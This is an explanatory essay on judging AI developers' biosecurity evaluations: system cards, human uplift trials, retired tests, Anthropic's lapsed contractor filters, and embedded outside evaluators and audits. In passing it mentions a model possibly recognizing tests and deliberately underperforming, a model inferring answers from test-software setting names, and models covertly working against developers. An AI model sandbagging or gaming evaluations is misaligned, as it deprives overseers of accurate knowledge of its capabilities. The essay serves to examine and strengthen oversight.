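OpenAI's account of an exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), describes how the test was run but discloses almost none of the findings. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel biological threats from a helpful-only version of the model. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is looking for dangerous ideas. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. OpenAI withheld the findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, but it quoted the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

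Readers can learn a fair amount from this. The experts had a helpful-only version of the model, so refusals can't explain the result, and they were well qualified to recognize a dangerous idea. The main weakness is the minimal prompting. It fairly tests what a beginner would get from the model at first, but a specialist would ask better questions and follow up the promising answers. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who matter most for novel weapons. The two experts may also share blind spots, and the passage doesn't give their hours or the number of attempts they made.

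The experts looked for information about existing threats as well as novel ones, but the verdict OpenAI quoted covers only the model's ability to come up with its own ideas. Readers don't learn whether the model revealed anything sensitive about known threats, and they could easily miss that gap without the description of the task.

OpenAI is open about the limits of some other new tests. One, by Sequitur Research, required GPT-6.2 Astra to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance. OpenAI says that it does not yet have a threshold for worrying performance, so the result cannot show whether the model's performance is worrying. Another test asks the model to predict the outcomes of unpublished biology experiments, using 21 results from seven academics. OpenAI labels it exploratory, and readers have good reason to agree because the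 sample is so small.

#### Could readers reach their own verdict?

The GPT-6.2 card has about 16 pages on biology and chemistry, but they left one experienced reader undecided. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, doubted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the models deserved the Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't". He noted that scores had slipped slightly on the High tests and improved a little on the Critical ones, and he worried that the model might recognize the tests and deliberately do worse. More detail about prompts, hours or testers would not remove that worry, because it concerns the model's behavior.

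He gave biology only a few sentences, so his uncertainty partly reflects how little attention he paid to it. Outside biologists who spent longer on the Mythos 5.1 card made more use of it. The card listed the resources that Anthropic gave the model in one test, so the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* could challenge them. The criticism was specific enough for Anthropic to address by rerunning the test with a bigger budget.

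Readers can also judge a company's decision process separately from the decision itself. In a review of an earlier card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards but thought that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic later judged that Opus 5 did not meet CB-2, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether that judgment was correct.

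### Studies that readers could recalculate

Readers have learned much more from experiments with human participants, because researchers usually publish how many people took part, how long they had and how much the groups differed. Three well-known studies reported null results with enough detail for outsiders to reconsider those results. The last column shows roughly how large an effect each study could detect.

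| Study | Participants | Time | Main result | Chance of detecting an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | About a dozen small teams | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | No significant difference between plans made with and without AI | About 80% for an effect of nearly two standard deviations |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Up to five hours | Small gains with GPT-4, not significant | About 80% for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, before correction |
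| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 73% for a tripling of the odds |

A standard deviation measures how much results vary from one person or team to the next. By convention, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations already counts as large.

#### RAND's planning exercise

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had teams role-play planning a biological attack. Some teams had an AI model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. RAND published the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), and concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with.

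RAND's comparison had too few teams for its null result to be strong evidence. If AI improves the plans by a full standard deviation, a study of roughly that size, with four teams working without a model and eight with one, has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. Assuming a 5% false-alarm rate, a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that AI helps this much, and a 70% chance that it doesn't help, should lower the 30% only to 24% after the null result.

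RAND acknowledged that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful, so its result could not show how soon a better model might become useful. It did not name the models, so readers couldn't repeat the exercise with the same versions or check how much the models' refusals had hindered the teams.

#### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI randomly gave half of its participants GPT-4 and internet access, and the other half internet access alone. Both groups answered questions about the steps of creating a biological threat, and the experts in the GPT-4 group used a research version of the model that did not refuse to answer. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI concluded that the model provided at most a mild uplift.

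Whether the experts' gain in accuracy was statistically significant depended on how OpenAI accounted for testing several outcomes in both groups. OpenAI applied a correction because testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. If a study tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and AI affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. OpenAI disclosed that the experts' gain would have been significant if accuracy had been the only outcome.

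The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus soon argued that the correction was a mistake and that the study was more worrying than OpenAI had suggested. In a small study, correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group, an effect must be about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Correcting for ten outcomes raises that threshold to about 1.1 standard deviations. Marcus was right that "not significant" did not mean "no effect", though OpenAI had a sound reason to guard against false alarms.

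Because OpenAI published the size of the gain, readers could learn something from the study without settling that dispute. The best estimate was that GPT-4 helped experts a little, but the data were also compatible with no help or much more help. The study was short, and its participants worked alone and did no lab work, so it provides little evidence about what a team could do over several months.

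#### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues avoided the last of those problems by putting novices in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most reassuring outcome afterward. The headline percentages are based on very few successes. Four of 77 participants in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the other group. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

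A reader told only that the trial found "no significant uplift" would miss detailed results that suggest more of a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a result just short of significance. For each task, the researchers also estimated the probability that people with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and these estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

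The published dates and models also let readers see that the trial's result is becoming outdated. On its virology test, SecureBio measured scores of 44% for o3, a leading model of spring 2025, and about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that scores higher on troubleshooting questions may not make a beginner more skillful at the bench, but the trial cannot rule out that today's models would. Few people in either group finished the core tasks, so a new trial would need many more participants or easier tasks.

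### When verdicts changed

Developers' judgments about biological risk changed most clearly with new models, when they stopped ruling out dangerous capabilities and switched on stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 had not reached High capability in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as High. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had made a similar change for Claude Opus 4 in May.

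Neither decision proved that the earlier verdict was wrong, since the models were different and the companies weren't sure about the new ones either. That makes it hard to check how well process disclosures predict mistakes. A doctor can find out later whether a patient who tested negative had the disease, but outsiders have no such record for models that developers cleared on biological risk.

Readers had some warning of both changes, mostly from the scores and the companies' comments on them. OpenAI had said its models were close to the threshold and had published o3's scores beside those of experts. Its description of the virology test helped less. The company disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, but readers could not know that this format did not show o3's improvement until SecureBio published results in the harder format.

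In the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published three months before Opus 4, Anthropic warned that models were doing so well on its LAB-Bench tests that it no longer considered the tests valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic dropped this caveat from the Claude 4 card and simply said that the new models were below the threshold. Readers would have counted those tests as reassuring unless they had also read the earlier card.

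In August 2026 Anthropic downgraded an earlier assessment of its safeguards after finding that biology filters had been off for its contractors. Readers could not have learned of this problem from any description of how the company tested its models, because the fault was in how it ran them.

OpenAI has withdrawn tests more readily than conclusions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it retired two interim tests it had used to help judge Critical capability. In one, the model had to identify which of five very similar proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. The threshold was 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the views of OpenAI's own specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% both with and without its refusal training.

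When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer. A model that knows this can score 20% by picking one protein at random, which is two-thirds of the threshold without using any biology. The flaw would raise scores, so it does not explain a score of zero. If a model gets credit for naming only the right protein, even random guessing should score above 0.0%. Perhaps GPT-6 Astra usually named several proteins, or none. Whatever the reason, a score this low may reflect how the model approached the task more than what it knew.

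In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and had to beat a free design tool in 90% of 550 tasks. GPT-6 Astra beat it in 62 (11.27%). Other AI models had scored the designs by predicting how strongly proteins would bind to them, and OpenAI decided that it needed tests based on laboratory measurements. Any biologist who knew how the scoring worked could have raised that objection from the start. The flaw in the protein test, however, came to light only in the transcripts, which OpenAI does not publish.

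## Can a reader trust a process statement that outsiders cannot check?

Readers know about the flaw in OpenAI's protein test because OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and reported what they found. Every process disclosure depends on the developer or tester to report what happened. The public cannot confirm either that SecureBio's three scientists questioned GPT-5.5 for 22 hours or what the model told them. When a developer withholds a finding and describes the testing instead, readers still have to trust its account, but about different facts.

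Even modest doubt about those facts considerably weakens a null result. Suppose a reader thinks a test's sensitivity is 0.9 if the description is accurate and 0.3 if it isn't, and is 80% sure the description is accurate. The overall sensitivity is then 0.78, and a null result lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 9%. If the reader were certain the description was accurate, the same result would lower it to 4%.

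### False, selective and box-ticking statements

A false process statement does the same damage whether the testers lied or made an honest mistake. If one filter is still running and the testers don't know it, they will report in good faith that the filters were off, and readers will put too much trust in a null result. Someone with access to the timesheets, settings and server logs could usually catch the error.

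A selective statement is accurate but leaves out something that would change the reader's mind. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report may contain an example, though it concerns AI research rather than biology. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that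 the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

No one could have caught this by checking the public sentence, because it matched Anthropic's best estimate. METR could judge the sentence only because it had seen what Anthropic left out. A biology disclosure could mislead in the same way by giving a team's total hours without mentioning that only one member knew any virology.

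Box-ticking is testing that is actually done and honestly reported but adds little chance of detecting a dangerous capability. If 50 students each spend ten hours questioning the public product, the developer can truthfully report 500 hours of outside red teaming. But those hours add almost no chance of detection if the product's filters hide the capability or no student would recognize a dangerous answer. Readers are more likely to catch this failure themselves than other failures, provided that the disclosure also gives the model version and the testers' backgrounds.

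### What silence tells a reader

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will disclose such facts without being forced to. If a seller can prove that its product is good, buyers will take silence as a sign that it is bad, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose five developers each report a null result, from tests with sensitivities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each knows its own figure and can prove it without effort or expense. If all five say nothing, readers assume the average, 0.5. The developers at 0.7 and 0.9 therefore gain by disclosing, which lowers the average among the silent to 0.3. The developer at 0.5 then gains by disclosing too, the average falls to 0.2, and the developer at 0.3 follows. Only the developer at 0.1 stays silent, and readers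 can infer its figure from that.

The result changes a great deal when the assumptions do:

| Conditions | Developers that stay silent | Sensitivity that readers assume for them |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disclosing costs as much as losing 0.25 of sensitivity in readers' eyes | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Half of all developers never measured their sensitivity, and readers can't tell which | 0.1, 0.3 and all that never measured | About 0.41 |

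In the second row, a developer with a decent test stays silent and gets too little credit. In biology, disclosing details of a test could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers keep elicitation methods within trusted networks, so careful and careless developers have the same respectable reason to stay silent, and readers learn little from their silence.

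In the third row, the worst developer benefits most, because readers treat it as four times better than it is. This row is probably closest to reality, since laboratories almost never report a detection rate from a positive control and readers can't tell whether a laboratory has one.

By contrast, a developer gives up almost nothing by disclosing how many hours its testers worked, and it must have at least a rough figure if it employed them. Readers who follow the unraveling argument should therefore assume that a system card that omits the hours describes a short test. Developers often omit them, which suggests that few readers penalize them for it.

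The argument also assumes that developers can prove what they disclose. If nobody can check, the developer at 0.1 can claim 0.9 as easily as the developer at 0.9 can, so readers learn little from either a claim or silence. Laws against false statements help a little, but the main remedy is to let someone inspect the evidence.

### The missing biology filters

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could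 not have screened out even the less skilled attackers in its CB-1 category.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red teaming. Sixty-two is very few compared with 133 million exchanges, but the search was also a test, and its value depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed.

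Anthropic noticed the gap itself and revised the verdict it published in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's report for security specialists, describes a "quiet retroactive downgrade" for known chemical and biological weapons, though the risk rating rose no higher than "low".

An outsider would have struggled to find the gap. Someone testing the public product would have seen its filters working. A contractor might have received a worrying answer, but would not have known that a filter should have blocked it. A reviewer of Anthropic's documents would probably have missed the gap too, because documents show how a company intended a system to work, not how it operates, as the Frontier Model Forum points out in its report on third-party assessments. The logs would have shown no obvious problem either, so an evaluator would have had to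 send test requests through the contractor platform or notice that records were missing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related case for letting evaluators work inside companies. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and that testers who see only its final version cannot examine those controls.

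The missing filters show that a company can sincerely describe conditions that did not exist, and keep doing so for most of a year. They do not undermine Anthropic's capability verdicts, because they are not evidence of what its models can do. A similar mistake in a capability test, such as leaving a filter on, would also be easier to spot, because the testers would see unexpected refusals.

### Who can check, and on what terms

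A developer may write in a system card that it "worked with" an outside organization, but the organization did not necessarily check anything. The Frontier Model Forum lists three roles for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, trying different methods, and supplying skills and staff that the developer lacks. In the third role, assessors help produce the evidence, so someone else still has to check it. Even in the first role, a reviewer who reads only the test design can judge whether the test measures the right skill but cannot find mistakes made while running it.

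In autumn 2026, two companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Anthropic shows its evaluators evidence it considers too sensitive to make public, and they publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail.

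The table compares these two arrangements with more traditional ones.

| Who checks | Access | Funding | Redactions | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, for several developers | Requests a near-final model and one without filters or safety training | Sometimes asks companies to cover costs, never depending on results | Developers can mark confidential business information but can't hide unfavorable results | Its own reports, where publication is safe |
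| UK AISI, for OpenAI | Regular tests of biological safeguards, with non-public tools | UK government | Depend on a voluntary agreement | Publishes general trends and some results |
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | No payment | Anthropic can require some; METR can disclose them and say whether they mattered | No veto for Anthropic |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No payment; OpenAI provides computing and equipment | OpenAI can request them; Transluce can say whether they mattered | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

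SecureBio is the only private evaluator in the table that focuses on biology. To check whether developers have tuned a model to its tests, it keeps some tasks to itself and compares the model's results on those with the model's results on the tasks it shares. A model trained to fail only the shared tasks would show a mismatch.

The other private evaluators have much deeper access, but to study different risks. OpenAI's four assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will study both misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and the systems that monitor models. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat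 Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

METR's published assessments at Anthropic cover AI research and sabotage by models. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, but the employee-like access Anthropic announced is for METR's team. The outside evaluator with the most access therefore does not yet appear to examine biological risk, the area where developers withhold the most.

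OpenAI's pilot also falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his pledge of "employee level" access with a much more restrictive program. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which may be as useful to readers as the findings.

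Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that would expose a false statement.

#### Government testers

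Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, and some of their staff can see classified material. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week since May 2025. The US center, CAISI, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

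But developers can withdraw this access, because the agreements are voluntary. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. In December, the Foreign Office told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). Both can be true, since the government did not say that the institute tests every leading model, so a reader who wants to know about a particular model still needs a statement about that model.

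#### Independence and redactions

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

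METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, using non-public material, and found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published that. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR can criticize a decision but cannot stop it.

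Redactions limit what even an independent evaluator can show. METR has tried to reduce this problem by judging the redactions. For an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short notice that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. A biology evaluator could easily publish such a notice without revealing anything hazardous.

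A process statement works less well when the redactions are extensive. After Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI research, a committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on December 4, 2026. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

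The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied by letter the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. His argument would be weaker for a report on biological weapons, because every additional reader adds some risk of a leak that could help an attacker. But a few more readers with security clearance would add little risk, and they could review the original checker's work.

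### How much assurance an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public disclosure alone can't justify trust in the leading companies, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for stating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure how much an auditor has to rely on the company's own claims, whereas the access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues describe what a tester can do with a model.

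| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for leading AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
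| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An expert at AAL-1 could catch box-ticking by noticing that a test used the wrong model version or the wrong kind of tester. Selective disclosure is harder to catch at that level because the company supplies most of the information. Only AAL-4 would rule out a determined lie. The STREAM standard accepts a signed attestation, but this is much weaker evidence if the auditor saw only what the company chose to provide. Readers therefore need to know the audit's level as well as its conclusion.

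Two other parts of the proposal are relevant to the missing biology filters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal uses of its models, and not only its public products. They also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. An audit of Anthropic's public product in mid-2025 would have missed the contractor platforms, but a company-wide audit might have found them, especially if the auditors had tested each way of accessing the models.

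To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. Some of its contributors work for organizations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That work gives them a stake in a larger role for auditors, but also more experience than most people have of what companies refuse to show.

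### Are unchecked statements better than none?

A precise statement is useful even if the public cannot check it, because somebody else usually can. The testers and the people who gave them access know whether the testing hours and model version given in a system card are correct. Any of them could report a false statement to a regulator or a journalist, and a court could demand the records.

Published statements also make later corrections visible. Readers could see that Anthropic had changed its mind in August because it had published a verdict in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that the company had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. He was moderately reassured, provided that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of any voluntary disclosure have to assume.

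The opposing view is that a detailed statement makes a company look trustworthy before anyone has checked whether it is. Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. Gyges argues that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Readers may similarly take a list of testing hours, tools and doctorates as proof of rigor, even though the developer could have invented the list or included only the flattering parts.

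Fines give readers little reason to trust a process statement. California's law allows up to $1 million for each violation. If regulators caught one false statement in 20, a company with revenue above $500 million would face an expected penalty of at most $50,000 per false statement. Damage to its reputation and the risk that an employee speaks out are probably stronger deterrents.

These deterrents work only against people who know they are misleading the public. They give a company good reason not to invent testers or hours, so a precise claim about either deserves some credit. They do much less to prevent honest mistakes, since nobody fears exposure for an error they haven't noticed. Anthropic's staff were not knowingly misleading anyone during the 11 months when the filters were off, so someone had to test the system to discover that it did not match its description.
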